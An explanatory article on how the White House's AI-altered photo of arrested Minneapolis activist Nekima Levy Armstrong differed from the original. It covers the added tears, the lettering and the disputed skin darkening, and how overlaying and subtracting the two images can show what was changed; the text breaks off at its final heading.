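# How the White House's altered image of Nekima Levy Armstrong differed from the original

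## The arrest and the two posts

On 22 January 2026 Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, posted a photograph of a federal agent leading Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney from Minneapolis, away under arrest. Levy Armstrong's face was calm. About half an hour later, the official White House account on X posted a version that showed her sobbing. Journalists and forensic analysts soon worked out that the White House had published an edited copy of Noem's picture. "The Noem image" means the photo as Noem posted it, unaltered as far as anyone knows except for a blur over the agent's face. "The White House image" means the later version, with the crying face and added text.

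Levy Armstrong was 49 at the time. She taught law at the University of St. Thomas in Minneapolis from 2003 to 2016, and in 2015 and 2016 she was president of the city's chapter of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. She ran for mayor in 2017 and came fifth. Locally, she is known mostly for protesting. In November 2015, after Minneapolis police shot and killed a Black man named Jamar Clark, she was among the first of roughly 40 demonstrators arrested for blocking an interstate highway. She also joined the 2020 protests over the murder of George Floyd.

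### The protest and the charges

In January 2026 people in Minneapolis and St. Paul were protesting against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. Earlier that month an ICE officer had shot and killed a Minneapolis woman, Renee Good. Levy Armstrong and other activists had learned that a lay pastor at Cities Church, a Southern Baptist congregation in St. Paul, appeared to run ICE's field office in Minnesota. On Sunday 18 January they went into the church during the morning service and chanted against him.

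On the Department of Justice's public case page, *United States vs. Levy-Armstrong et al*, prosecutors describe about 40 "agitators" who entered the church that morning in a "coordinated takeover-style attack", forced the pastor to end the service and left congregants fleeing in fear for their safety. The church had made a similar complaint two days after the protest, adding that the demonstrators had frightened children. The defendants call the protest a nonviolent political demonstration in their *Joint Motion to Dismiss Counts One and Two*. Both sides agree that the protesters entered and disrupted the service, but they dispute whether the protesters' conduct inside amounted to threats or physical obstruction. The criminal case largely depends on that question.

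Federal agents arrested Levy Armstrong and two other protesters, Chauntyll Louisa Allen and William Kelly, on the morning of Thursday 22 January. The Justice Department had asked a magistrate judge to approve eight warrants, but he found probable cause for only three. He also rejected a charge against Levy Armstrong under the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, one of two charges the department had sought against her. Congress passed that law in 1994 after violent protests at abortion clinics, but it also covers places of worship. Levy Armstrong left custody the day after her arrest.

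Levy Armstrong now faces two felony counts, conspiracy against the right of religious freedom and interference with that right under the FACE Act, which carry a combined maximum of 20 years in prison. The indictment restored the FACE Act charge, which the magistrate judge had refused in January. All 38 defendants have pleaded not guilty, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026). They include the former CNN anchor Don Lemon and another journalist, Georgia Fort, who were both still seeking dismissal on 9 November, as Hoggard (2026) reported in *Journalists Don Lemon, Georgia Fort seek dismissal in St. Paul church protest*. The court scheduled four hearings between 3 and 10 November on more than five dozen motions. As of early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling on the requests for dismissal.

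### Three posts in 86 minutes

The times for the morning of the arrest come from an Associated Press fact check, which the San Mateo Daily Journal ran as *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*. They are in Eastern time, an hour ahead of Minnesota.

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the arrest on X at 9:28 a.m. At 10:21 a.m., Noem posted the photograph, which shows Levy Armstrong walking, composed, in front of an agent whose face is blurred. Noem posted it from two accounts, but the fact check lists a time for only one of the posts. At 10:54 a.m., 33 minutes after the timed post, the White House account posted its own version, in which Levy Armstrong has tears running down her face. The caption called her "a far-left agitator".

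The 33 minutes between the two posts show that the public saw Noem's version first, but they are a weak guide to how long the editor had to work. Noem and the White House belong to the same administration, and the public timeline doesn't rule out that White House staff had the photo before she published it.

The White House's post had drawn about 2.5 million views by that afternoon and more than 6 million by early February. X counts a view each time a signed-in user sees a post, so these figures don't show how many people saw the image, and they leave out anyone who saw it on television or in a screenshot elsewhere. Many replies to the post suggested that someone had manipulated the picture, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

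Senior officials helped circulate both versions. CBS News reported that Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered one. Accounts differ on which version Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, shared. The New York Times' *White House Posts Photo Altered to Show Arrested Minnesota Protester Crying* (2026) reports that she shared Noem's post, which showed Levy Armstrong with a calm face. The Guardian reported that she shared the altered image. Both reports could be right if she reshared each post that day.

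The White House and the president had both posted artificial pictures before. Two days before the arrest, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated scene of himself holding an American flag in Greenland, with Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside him. Earlier posts had shown him as a king, and as a fighter pilot dropping excrement on demonstrators. Few people would mistake the fighter pilot image for a photograph, but the picture of Levy Armstrong looked like an ordinary news photo of a real event from that morning, and only her reaction was invented. A White House spokesman later called the post a meme.

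Levy Armstrong also had a practical worry, because she might face a jury. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told CBS News that the government was prejudicing potential jurors by posting a fictitious picture. The New York Times described two ways the image could hurt the prosecution. Most federal courts bar prosecutors from making remarks outside court that could sway potential jurors, and her lawyers could argue that the post was such a remark. They could also offer it as evidence that the Justice Department bore her ill will and charged her vindictively, an argument that can in theory end a case. The defendants have since filed a motion alleging selective or vindictive prosecution. MPR News mentions both the motion and the doctored photo in its November report, but does not connect them.

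### Two ways to make a calm face cry

A digital photo is a grid of coloured dots called pixels. Editing a face means changing the colours of its pixels, and there are two main ways to do this.

The older method is retouching by hand in a program such as Adobe Photoshop. To turn a neutral expression into a sob, a retoucher first selects the face so that later edits don't affect the rest of the picture. The retoucher then uses a warping tool to stretch the brows, eyelids and corners of the mouth into new positions. If the mouth has to open, the retoucher must also add the teeth and tongue missing from the original, either by painting them or by taking them from a photo of somebody else and matching the angle and light. Tears need thin bright highlights with a little shadow beside them, and the skin has to look wet. Finally, the new parts need the same grain and sharpness as the old ones, or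 the face will look pasted on.

Retouching a photo to make someone appear to be crying takes practice, because crying changes most of the face at once and people are very good at noticing when a face looks slightly wrong. A skilled retoucher might make a passable version in about half an hour, but most people could not make one at all.

The newer way is generative editing, in which an AI image model changes part of a photo according to a written instruction. The user uploads the picture and types something like "make her cry". Developers have trained the model on an enormous number of images, many of them paired with descriptions, and from these it has learned the statistical patterns that connect a word like "crying" with the way crying faces look in photographs. In one common design, known as diffusion, the program starts from random visual noise and removes it in a series of small steps,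 each steered by both the uploaded photo and the written instruction. The result is a new picture that closely resembles the old one in most places and differs where the instruction requires.

This is why the second method needs no skill. The hard parts of retouching are knowing how a forehead creases in distress and how light catches a wet cheek. The model learned both in training, so the user only has to make a request. The edit runs on the developer's servers and usually takes seconds, perhaps up to a minute. Users do not need specialist software either, because by January 2026 general-purpose AI tools such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok would edit an uploaded photo on request.

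Manual retouching and generative editing tend to leave different traces. A retoucher who selects only the face leaves every pixel outside the selection unchanged. Many generative models redraw the entire image, so small details that the instruction didn't mention can shift. The contrast is less clear on X because the site compresses uploaded pictures, which slightly alters pixels everywhere. Tiny differences between two copies of a photo are therefore expected even where nobody has edited anything.

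People sometimes combine AI with manual editing. Photoshop has had a generative tool since 2023, and an editor can easily have a model produce a face and then add lettering by hand. The White House image has both a changed face and added text, so it may have involved both methods. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the edit was probably made with AI, but that it was not clear how.

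## What was changed in the face, hair and text

The Noem image shows Levy Armstrong in black clothing, walking through what looks like an office with a federal agent behind her. Her arms are behind her back. Some reports describe her as handcuffed, including the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. Dupré's *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester’s Face So That She’s Sobbing*, on the technology site Futurism, says she "appears to be handcuffed", which is safer because her body probably hides her wrists from the camera.

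Alund reports for USA Today, in *White House appears to alter photo of lawyer arrested over protest*, that her mouth is closed and there are no tears on her face. Dupré adds that she is wearing bright pink lipstick. The Latin Times describes her as "looking ahead calmly". The same three words appear in *White House shares an altered photo of arrested Minnesota protester*, NBC News Clone's adapted copy of an NBC News story, so both descriptions probably come from one journalist.

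None of these journalists saw distress in Levy Armstrong's expression in the original photo. CBS News and the Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal called it neutral, and the Daily Herald called it blank. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026) describes her as composed, with a calm face. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* calls her "stalwart", and PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* describes a look of "detachment and defiance". These last two descriptions are more interpretive than a detail such as her closed mouth, which anyone can check against the photo, and may partly reflect what the writers already knew about her.

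### The new expression

In the White House image, Levy Armstrong's mouth is open, as Dupré, Alund and Thompson all reported. Thompson wrote in a Lead Stories fact check, *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest*, that her face looked contorted in anguish, "as if sobbing with her mouth open". AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) also mentions the open mouth. The strongest wording is in a Philadelphia Inquirer opinion column, *Trump officials used AI to distort a photo of an anti-ICE activist* (2026), which says she seems to be "sobbing hysterically". The column is less reliable than the news reports because it also says that Noem's account posted the doctored picture, while the news reports all say Noem posted the calm one.

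Opening the mouth is probably the biggest single change to the face, since the Noem image shows nothing of the inside of it.

Reporters mentioned the tears more than any other change, and their descriptions agree. Thompson, AFP, Alund, Dupré, CBS News, PetaPixel and the Daily Herald all describe tears running or streaming down her face or cheeks. The Daily Herald says she appears to be "openly weeping".

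Fewer people mentioned the brows. Thompson described them as furrowed, and AFP reported a wrinkled forehead, which is probably the same change, since drawing the brows together creases the skin around them. Others described the whole face. CBS News said she looked distressed, and the digital rights group EFF wrote that the edit rearranged her features so that she appeared "sobbing or distraught". Both descriptions are consistent with furrowed brows but don't confirm them. People also open their mouths to shout or laugh, and some laugh until they cry, but the furrowed brows make the face hard to read as anything except sobbing.

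Two other changes were each reported by only one outlet. Dupré noticed that the pink lipstick was gone, and The New York Times described Levy Armstrong's hair in the White House image as disheveled. Dupré wrote that everything else in the picture was the same, but her examples were the position of Levy Armstrong's body, the agent and the background, so she may not have been thinking of the hair. A single report is weak evidence, but these two are easier to trust because readers can check them against the two published pictures.

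Adding tears did not require removing the lipstick or messing up the hair. An AI model told to make her cry might have changed both while redrawing her head. A retoucher who replaced the mouth by hand could also have lost the lipstick, but messing up the hair would have been extra work. Somebody may have wanted the hair untidy to add to the impression that she had lost her composure. The two details therefore don't show how the edit was made. Some outlets also saw darker skin, which is harder to judge by eye than an open mouth.

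### The words on the picture and around it

The White House also added text to the photo. Thompson's transcription begins with "ARRESTED", which Dupré described as large and bold. The text below it reads "FAR-LEFT AGITATOR NEKIMA LEVY ARMSTRONG FOR ORCHESTRATING CHURCH RIOTS IN MINNESOTA", followed by the name of the White House.

The post also had a caption outside the picture, which Thompson recorded: "WE DO NOT TOLERATE ATTACKS ON PLACES OF WORSHIP." Several news reports, including an Associated Press (2026) story from the day after the arrest, use the word "caption" for the lettering inside the picture. Only that lettering stayed with the image when people saved it and posted it elsewhere, so the accusation and the White House's name remained attached to the crying face.

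Noem's picture had no words on it, and she made her case in the text of the post. She wrote that FBI agents and Homeland Security investigators had made the arrest, and that Levy Armstrong had "played a key role in orchestrating the Church Riots". She cited the charge under section 241 of Title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime to conspire against people's exercise of their constitutional rights. She ended by arguing that the First Amendment does not give anyone the right to obstruct another person's worship.

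The White House's main accusation, that Levy Armstrong was "orchestrating" church riots, also appears in Noem's post. Both posts state it as fact, though no court had convicted her. Neither of the two charges she now faces is for rioting. The White House added the label "far-left agitator" and dropped nearly all the legal context of the arrest: the agencies, the statute and the statement that she was being charged. A reader of Noem's post could at least tell that a criminal case was beginning, but the lettering on the White House image goes straight from "arrested" to what she supposedly did.

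### No sign of an edit

Nothing in the White House's post indicated that the face was artificial. Thompson, AFP, the Daily Herald and Dupré all noted that it had no disclaimer. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* described the picture as highly realistic, with no watermark or other indicator of doctoring. NOTUS evidently meant a visible mark. Some AI tools also hide a watermark in the pixels, but only software can detect it, so it doesn't help somebody scrolling through X. The White House's name on the picture showed who had published it and, if anything, made the picture look more official.

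The only label came from other X users. PetaPixel reported that the post had acquired a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate, and that X displays under a post if enough raters with differing views find it helpful. The note called the image "digitally altered" and pointed out that the White House had not disclosed this. PetaPixel did not say when the note had appeared, but the post already had millions of views when the article was published the next day. When people copied the picture, the note stayed on X.

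### Why the face was easy to believe

NOTUS also observed that the change was apparent only by comparison with the version Noem's department had posted. Many people who replied to the White House suspected manipulation, but Noem's version, which showed Armstrong calm, had been on X for half an hour by then, and some of them had probably seen it.

Without the Noem image for comparison, a viewer has little evidence that the photo was altered. People who look for fakes tend to check for mangled hands, garbled writing or shadows that fall the wrong way. Those checks turn up nothing here because the room, the agent and Levy Armstrong's body match a real photograph. That leaves the face, and a crying face is not suspicious in itself. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) separates edits that break the laws of physics from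 edits that don't. If a man's shadow falls to the left and his car's falls to the right, a careful viewer can tell from the photo alone that the scene would need two suns. Retouching a stranger's face usually creates no such contradiction. Most people who saw the White House's post had never met Levy Armstrong and didn't know how she behaves when arrested.

*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) suggests that this kind of plausibility makes an edit harder to recognise. Deng showed photos to 59 people, asked them whether AI had modified each one, and used their webcams to track where they looked. In one photo, a dog was replaced with either a cat or a toaster, and the edited area was the same size in both versions. Deng found no clear difference in how strongly plausible and implausible edits drew the eye, but the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high when the edit made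 no sense in the scene. People also more often looked right at a plausible edit without recognising it as one. The picture of Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest is much closer to the plausible edits, but this is only an analogy, because Deng replaced objects and did not alter expressions. Webcams also track eyes only roughly.

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a much larger data set of about 287,000 answers from an online quiz that more than 12,500 people played in August 2024. Players were right 62 percent of the time overall, but less than half the time for real photos in which AI had replaced one element. The researchers' explanation for the difficulty is that most of the pixels in such a picture are genuine.

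However, players in the same study did best on pictures of people, perhaps because humans are practised at reading faces. The same skill might have helped some viewers sense that something was wrong with the sob, though I would not put much weight on this.

The quiz players knew that some of the pictures were fake and were trying to spot them, whereas most people scrolling through X were not looking for fakes. Roca and colleagues also expected people to do worse than their figures showed when judging images from newer tools. The source of the picture probably made viewers even less suspicious. As The Philadelphia Inquirer argued, many people would assume an image was accurate because it came from a verified account at the top of the government.

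Detection software has some trouble with partial edits too. *RLDF* (Reddy and Das, 2026) tested 12 detectors on real faces with pasted-in pieces of AI-swapped faces, such as the eyes or the mouth. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one detector, FatFormer, fell from 0.85 on an earlier collection of fakes to about 0.74 on these. The White House image is a less extreme case, because its changes run from the forehead to the mouth.

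### What the tears add to the accusation

Without the lettering, a picture of a woman sobbing beside an agent wouldn't explain why she is upset, and she might look like a victim. The lettering gives the reason by presenting her as caught by the government for "orchestrating church riots". The same lettering over the calm face would have accused her just as harshly, but she would have seemed unshaken, whereas the tears make her appear to crumble under the accusation.

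Levy Armstrong did not cry during the arrest, according to her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was there. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that she also looked composed in a video of the arrest that her nonprofit later released. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that officials had not seen her broken, so "they needed to manufacture an image of me broken". She was guessing at the motive, but her description of the effect seems accurate. Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, made a similar point to the Daily Herald. He called the picture "completely plausible" and said that the alteration demeaned her.

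Jeffrey Lichtman, a defense lawyer, told The Intercept that the post could hurt Levy Armstrong in court. The picture "makes her look weak and scared", he said, and some people might take that for guilt. Jurors could draw that inference even though innocent people also cry when they are arrested. This is only a prediction, and others might just as well feel sorry for her. Lichtman also said he would try to use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution.

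Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, thought the altered image mattered less legally. He told The Intercept that he would work to stop the government from doing it again, but that no judge would dismiss the charges or impose a meaningful penalty over it. He was more outraged that the government had turned "a simple disorderly conduct case" into a federal prosecution. Kuby and Lichtman were mostly answering different questions, since a picture can colour a juror's view of a defendant even if a judge never acts on it.

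## Whether her skin was darkened

Several news outlets reported, with varying certainty, that Levy Armstrong's skin looked darker in the White House image than in the Noem image. The New York Times wrote that her skin "appears to have been darkened", and The Philadelphia Inquirer used almost the same words about her face. According to PetaPixel, The Guardian also said she appeared to have darker skin. Blavity, a news site for Black readers, said without qualification that her skin was darker than in the original. EFF went further, writing that the White House's version had been altered "to darken Armstrong's skin", which treats the darkening as a goal of the edit.

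Saying that Levy Armstrong's face looks darker in the altered image is different from saying that the edit darkened it, or that the editor meant to darken it.

The Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal and the CBS News report describe only the change in her expression. This is weak evidence that her skin stayed the same, because the fact check was about whether she had cried, which didn't require mentioning her skin.

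As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of her skin in the two images, so the reports of darkening rest on people looking at both pictures. These reports may not all be independent, since Blavity's article cites both the Guardian and the Times. People judge how bright something is partly by what surrounds it, so the same grey square looks darker on a white page than on a black one. The White House image has new lettering, an open mouth and no pink lipstick, any of which could affect how dark her skin seems. Her skin may still have been darkened, and this would be easy to check by measuring it in both images.

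### How to measure it

Anyone with both files could compare the brightness of her skin in about an hour. An image file stores a red, a green and a blue number for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. A stored value of 128 is about halfway up the scale but stands for only about 22 percent of the maximum light, so the first step is to convert the stored numbers into linear values, which are proportional to light and run from 0 to 1. For all but the darkest pixels, this means dividing by 255, adding 0.055, dividing by 1.055 and raising the result to the power 2.4.

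A standard formula then combines the three linear values into one figure for brightness, called Y:

Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

Green counts for most because human eyes are most sensitive to it.

The harder part is choosing which skin to measure. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) measured skin tone in 3,200 AI-generated pictures of people, and its precautions would help here. The software left out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and used the background to correct for the colour of the light. It also gave most weight to the most common skin colours in each face, which reduced the effect of glare and deep shadow. In the White House image, an average over the whole face would mix her skin with the open mouth, the wet streaks and the lips, where the lipstick is missing. A smooth part of the forehead or a dry part of the cheek would be better to measure. Averaging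 a few hundred pixels there would also cancel out most of the small errors that X introduces when it compresses a picture.

The skin measurements are of little use without a comparison from elsewhere in the picture. The Associated Press observed that the agent's badge and the lights shining through the curtain are in the same places in both images. The badge and a plain stretch of wall would be good controls. The lights are less suitable if they are pure white, because many darkening adjustments leave pure white unchanged.

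The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a patch of forehead in the Noem image has linear values of 0.30 for red, 0.18 for green and 0.10 for blue. Its brightness is 0.2126 × 0.30 + 0.7152 × 0.18 + 0.0722 × 0.10, or about 0.20. In the White House image, the same patch has values of 0.225, 0.135 and 0.075, which give a brightness of 0.15. The forehead is a quarter less bright, but how to interpret that difference depends on how much the brightness of the wall changed.

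| Wall in the Noem image (invented) | Wall in the White House image (invented) | Change in the wall | Change in the forehead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | −2% | −25% | The face is darker |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | −25% | −25% | The whole picture is darker |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | −10% | −25% | Some of both |

If the wall dims by 10 percent, the same dimming would take the forehead from 0.20 to 0.18. The forehead measures 0.15, about 17 percent darker than that. A careful analyst would use several control patches, some near the face and some far from it, in case the editor dimmed only part of the picture.

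### What could have made her face darker

The simplest explanation is that somebody darkened her skin on purpose, either by asking an AI tool to do it or by selecting her face in Photoshop and lowering the brightness. Either method would probably darken all the skin on her face by a similar amount and leave the wall unchanged.

A change of exposure would darken the whole picture, and it could have an innocent reason, because designers often dim a photo a little to make lettering stand out. However, Dupré wrote on Futurism that the background was the same in both versions. This is also a judgment by eye, but it is evidence against a large overall change.

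The new expression might also have added shadows. Furrowed brows and a wide-open mouth crease the forehead and the skin around the nose, and these dark creases would lower the face's average brightness even if the skin between them had not changed. Comparing smooth patches of skin would mostly avoid this problem. So would measuring her neck, if enough of it is visible, because a sob changes the neck much less.

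Finally, an AI model told only to make her appear to cry might have changed her skin tone as a side effect. This explanation is the hardest to distinguish from a deliberate edit because both could leave smooth skin evenly darker against an unchanged wall, and so give the same measurement. Choosing between them requires some idea of how AI editors usually behave.

### Whether AI editors change skin tone unasked

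AI image editors often change skin tone, but the best evidence suggests that they tend to lighten it. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They gave each portrait to three AI editors with 20 different instructions, producing 5,040 edited pictures. The instructions asked for the person to be shown as, for example, a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and none mentioned race or skin tone.

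Two AI models then compared each result with the original and scored the change in skin tone from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change and higher scores meant lighter skin. Skin came out lighter in 62 to 71 percent of the pictures, depending on the editor. The share was 72 to 75 percent for portraits of Black and Indian people and 44 percent for portraits of white people.

Human raters saw a smaller shift than the AI models did. Seo and colleagues recruited 30 people to score a sample, with three people judging each picture. On the same 500 images, the humans' average scores for the three editors ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, while the AI models' averages ranged from 3.46 to 3.64. Both sets of scores lean towards lighter skin, but the humans' averages are close to the score for no change.

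This makes an accidental darkening of Levy Armstrong's face somewhat less likely, though far from impossible. Roughly a quarter of the edits to portraits of Black people either left the skin tone unchanged or darkened it. Only 12 of the 84 portraits showed Black people, and none of the instructions were to add tears. All three image editors were models that anyone can download, so the results may not apply to commercial tools such as Gemini or Grok.

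The study also suggests that such a shift is easy to prevent. When Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's features, including skin tone, before the instruction, one editing model's skin-tone scores for Black portraits moved 0.72 points in the right direction. A prompt that said only "make her cry" would not have included that description.

AI editors often make other unrequested changes too. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) tested six editors, including Google's Nano Banana, on photos of celebrities. On average, the editors made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. Several editors changed a person's hair colour when told only to change the hairstyle. The count covered hair, hats, glasses and head direction, so it doesn't measure changes in skin tone. Nair and colleagues left out facial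 expressions because they are hard to judge. Still, the results make the missing lipstick and untidy hair in the White House image look like ordinary side effects of AI editing.

A darker face beside an unchanged wall would not show that somebody wanted Levy Armstrong's face darker, because an automatic retouching error can fall almost entirely on skin. *Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks* (2026) reports such an error in a test of a small AI retouching program on 70 portraits. On a scale from green to red, skin had an unintended shift of 7.03 units towards green, while everything else in the same photos shifted only 0.80. The comparison with Levy Armstrong's image is loose, because the researchers had deliberately degraded the portraits beforehand and the program failed to restore all the colour that the skin had lost. They also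 measured colour, not brightness.

AI models can also make skin darker in response to other details about a person. *TrueSkin* (2025) asked three image generators for people with particular skin tones and found that other details in the request affected the skin tone produced. Braided hair, for instance, tended to come with deeper skin. The generators made new pictures rather than editing photos, and the paper did not report on crying or arrests. The finding means only that an accidental shift towards darker skin is plausible in principle.

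The most useful experiment would be to run the Noem image through likely tools many times with an instruction that mentions only tears, then measure the forehead and the wall in each result. The Times got nearly identical images from Gemini and Grok, but its article does not give the instructions it used or any skin measurements. If the skin came out darker in most results, an accident would become the better explanation. If it hardly ever did, there would be more reason to suspect a deliberate edit, although the White House could have used a different tool or a longer instruction.

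### Why the darkening mattered to critics

Levy Armstrong told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the picture resembled racist Sambo and mammy imagery, with its "exaggerated features and darkened skin". Sambo and the mammy were stock figures, the first a lazy, childlike Black man and the second a devoted Black servant woman. Levy Armstrong said she felt "caricaturized", as Black people had been during slavery and Jim Crow segregation. Her comparison covers the sobbing as well as the skin, so a measurement that found no darkening would weaken only part of it.

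EFF argued that the only reason to darken the skin of someone under arrest would be to "reinforce colorist stereotypes and stoke the flames of racial prejudice". Colorism is prejudice against people with darker skin. The argument assumes that someone chose to darken her skin. If an AI model did it as a side effect, there was no motive for it, but the White House would still be responsible for publishing the image, and viewers would still see the same face.

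EFF also cited the best-known earlier case, the Time magazine cover of 27 June 1994, which showed the police mug shot of O.J. Simpson, the former football star charged with murdering his ex-wife and her friend. According to the Hoax Museum's *O.J.'s Darkened Mug Shot*, Time had asked the illustrator Matt Mahurin for an artistic interpretation of the photo, and he darkened it and shrank the prisoner number. The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For 'Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994) adds that Simpson's skin and stubble were darker while the background was lighter. Changing the exposure of the whole picture could not have darkened his skin and lightened the background at the same time.

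Newsweek put the same mug shot on its cover that week without altering it, so readers could compare the two magazines side by side on newsstands, much as X users could compare Noem's post with the White House's. Benjamin Chavis of the NAACP complained that Time had made Simpson look like "some kind of animal".

Time had labelled its picture an illustration on an inside page, as Poynter (2020) notes, so nobody had to prove that it was altered. The argument was over why the artist had darkened it. James Gaines, the managing editor, wrote that "no racial implication was intended, by Time or by the artist", according to EBSCO's *Time Magazine Cover Uses Altered O. J. Simpson Photo*. He later apologised to readers whom the cover had offended. Gaines had described the altered face as "an icon of tragedy", which gave an artistic reason for the change. Readers could accept that explanation and still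 think the cover made Simpson look more menacing. The case also shows a gap in EFF's argument, even when darkening is deliberate, because someone can darken a face on purpose without meaning to appeal to racial prejudice.

Scientific American's *The "Bad Is Black" Effect* describes six studies by Adam Alter of New York University and three colleagues on whether people link dark images with wrongdoing. In one experiment, people saw grainy surveillance pictures of two men and read that one had done something virtuous and the other something immoral, such as murder. They then matched the men to two headshots, one artificially darkened and the other lightened. People who held more negative views of darker-skinned minorities were more likely to pick the darker headshot for the immoral man. People who imagined his soul as a darker colour were also more likely to pick it, even after the researchers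 accounted for racial attitudes.

In that experiment, participants learned about the wrongdoing first and then answered questions about the face. It does not show that a darker picture of Levy Armstrong would make people think she is guilty, the effect her supporters would have most reason to fear.

The research by Alter and his colleagues may be more relevant to how the image came about. They also studied news articles about celebrities and politicians, and found that negative articles tended to run with darker photos, whatever the person's race. AI tools can produce several versions of an edit within minutes, and whoever made the White House image may have picked one from a batch. Someone who already thought of Levy Armstrong as a criminal could have felt that a darker version looked right without asking for darker skin. This is speculation, because the White House has not said how the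 image was made or how many versions there were.

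## How overlaying the images showed they were one photo

An overlay places one image on top of another at the same scale and position to show where they match. Several journalists and a forensic analyst compared the Noem image with the White House image, most of them using an overlay. Apart from Levy Armstrong's head and the added lettering, the details they checked lined up, including the blur over the agent's face. Two separate photographs of people walking would not match that closely, so both images must come from the same photo.

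The method needs a second copy of the picture, which people checking a suspicious photo often don't have. Here Noem's post supplied one.

### Lining up the two images

The analyst first scales both pictures to match, since X may show two posts at different sizes and an editor may have cropped one of them. To do this, the analyst can measure the distance between two points that appear in both pictures, such as a corner of the agent's badge and one of the lights behind the curtain. Suppose that distance is 400 pixels in the first image and 500 in the second. The second image then has to shrink to 80 percent of its size. The analyst then slides and rotates it until both points line up, and crops away anything that only one picture shows.

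Those two points would line up even in unrelated pictures, because the analyst aligned them. But if the agent's elbow, the folds of the curtain and a person in the background also line up with no further adjustment, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Software can do the same job with many more points. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning*, assembled about 420,000 pairs of original and AI-edited photos. They had to align the pictures because some models, including Gemini, may return a picture at a different size from the one uploaded. Their program finds matching details in the two pictures, then calculates the combination of shifting, stretching and tilting that lines up most of them.

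### Fading, flicking and subtracting

Once the images line up, the analyst can make the top one partly transparent and fade between them. Matching details stay sharp, while anything that has moved shows up as a double outline. Flicking back and forth often works better, because people easily notice the altered parts jumping while the rest stays still. A slider shows both images in one frame, split by a line that the reader drags across. If the agent's arm were in a different place in the second image, its edges wouldn't meet at the line.

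Subtraction does the comparison with arithmetic. In a greyscale picture, each pixel has a value from 0 for black to 255 for white. The analyst subtracts the value of each pixel in image B from the value of the same pixel in image A and ignores any minus sign, which gives the difference D:

D = |A − B|

For colour pictures, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SR-Edit*, do this separately for red, green and blue and take the average.

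The grid below shows an invented patch of 20 pixels at the edge of a face. Each cell lists the pixel's value in the Noem image, its value in the White House image, and the difference in brackets.

| Wall | Wall | Edge of cheek | Tear | Beside the tear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182, 180 (2) | 181, 182 (1) | 104, 101 (3) | 98, 131 (33) | 95, 82 (13) |
| 183, 184 (1) | 180, 178 (2) | 103, 105 (2) | 97, 168 (71) | 94, 70 (24) |
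| 181, 181 (0) | 182, 179 (3) | 105, 104 (1) | 99, 175 (76) | 96, 66 (30) |
| 182, 183 (1) | 181, 180 (1) | 102, 98 (4) | 98, 160 (62) | 95, 74 (21) |

In the first three columns, the differences range from 0 to 4 and average 1.75, which compression alone could easily cause. In the last two columns, they range from 13 to 76 and average about 41, because the editor has added a bright tear and a shadow beside it. If the analyst displays the differences as an image, with small ones dark and large ones bright, the altered part of the face stands out against a nearly black background.

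An alignment error of a single pixel would create false differences between the images. If the White House image sat one pixel too far to the left, the subtraction would compare a wall pixel of 181 with a cheek pixel of 101 in the top row. The difference would be 80, larger than any the tear produced, even though nobody had edited that part of the picture. Thin bright outlines around everything in the scene therefore usually mean that the images are poorly aligned.

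The analyst also has to decide how big a difference counts as a change. In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, Li and Chu (2026) blurred both pictures slightly to suppress compression noise, then counted a pixel as changed if it differed by more than 15. They ignored changed patches smaller than 100 pixels. In the invented grid, a cut-off of 15 would catch seven of the eight altered pixels and miss the one that differs by 13. A cut-off of 3 would catch all eight but also flag an unedited pixel at the edge of the cheek.

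The shape of the differences also helps tell a deliberate edit, which tends to form solid patches, from accidental differences, which are scattered specks. Wang and colleagues looked at AI-edited photos in which people had marked the edited areas by hand. The pixels that accounted for half of the total change formed 100 separate clusters inside the marked areas and 1,472 outside them.

Even so, subtraction alone cannot distinguish an edit from the changes that pictures ordinarily undergo online, such as resizing and recompression. In *Deep Image Comparator*, Black, Bui and colleagues (2021) call these changes "benign" and train a neural network to ignore them and highlight only editorial changes. A human analyst has to make the same distinction by judgment.

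Subtracting one arrest image from the other should show a solid patch over Levy Armstrong's face, another over the lettering, and faint specks elsewhere. This is a prediction, since no news outlet appears to have published such a comparison.

### What matched

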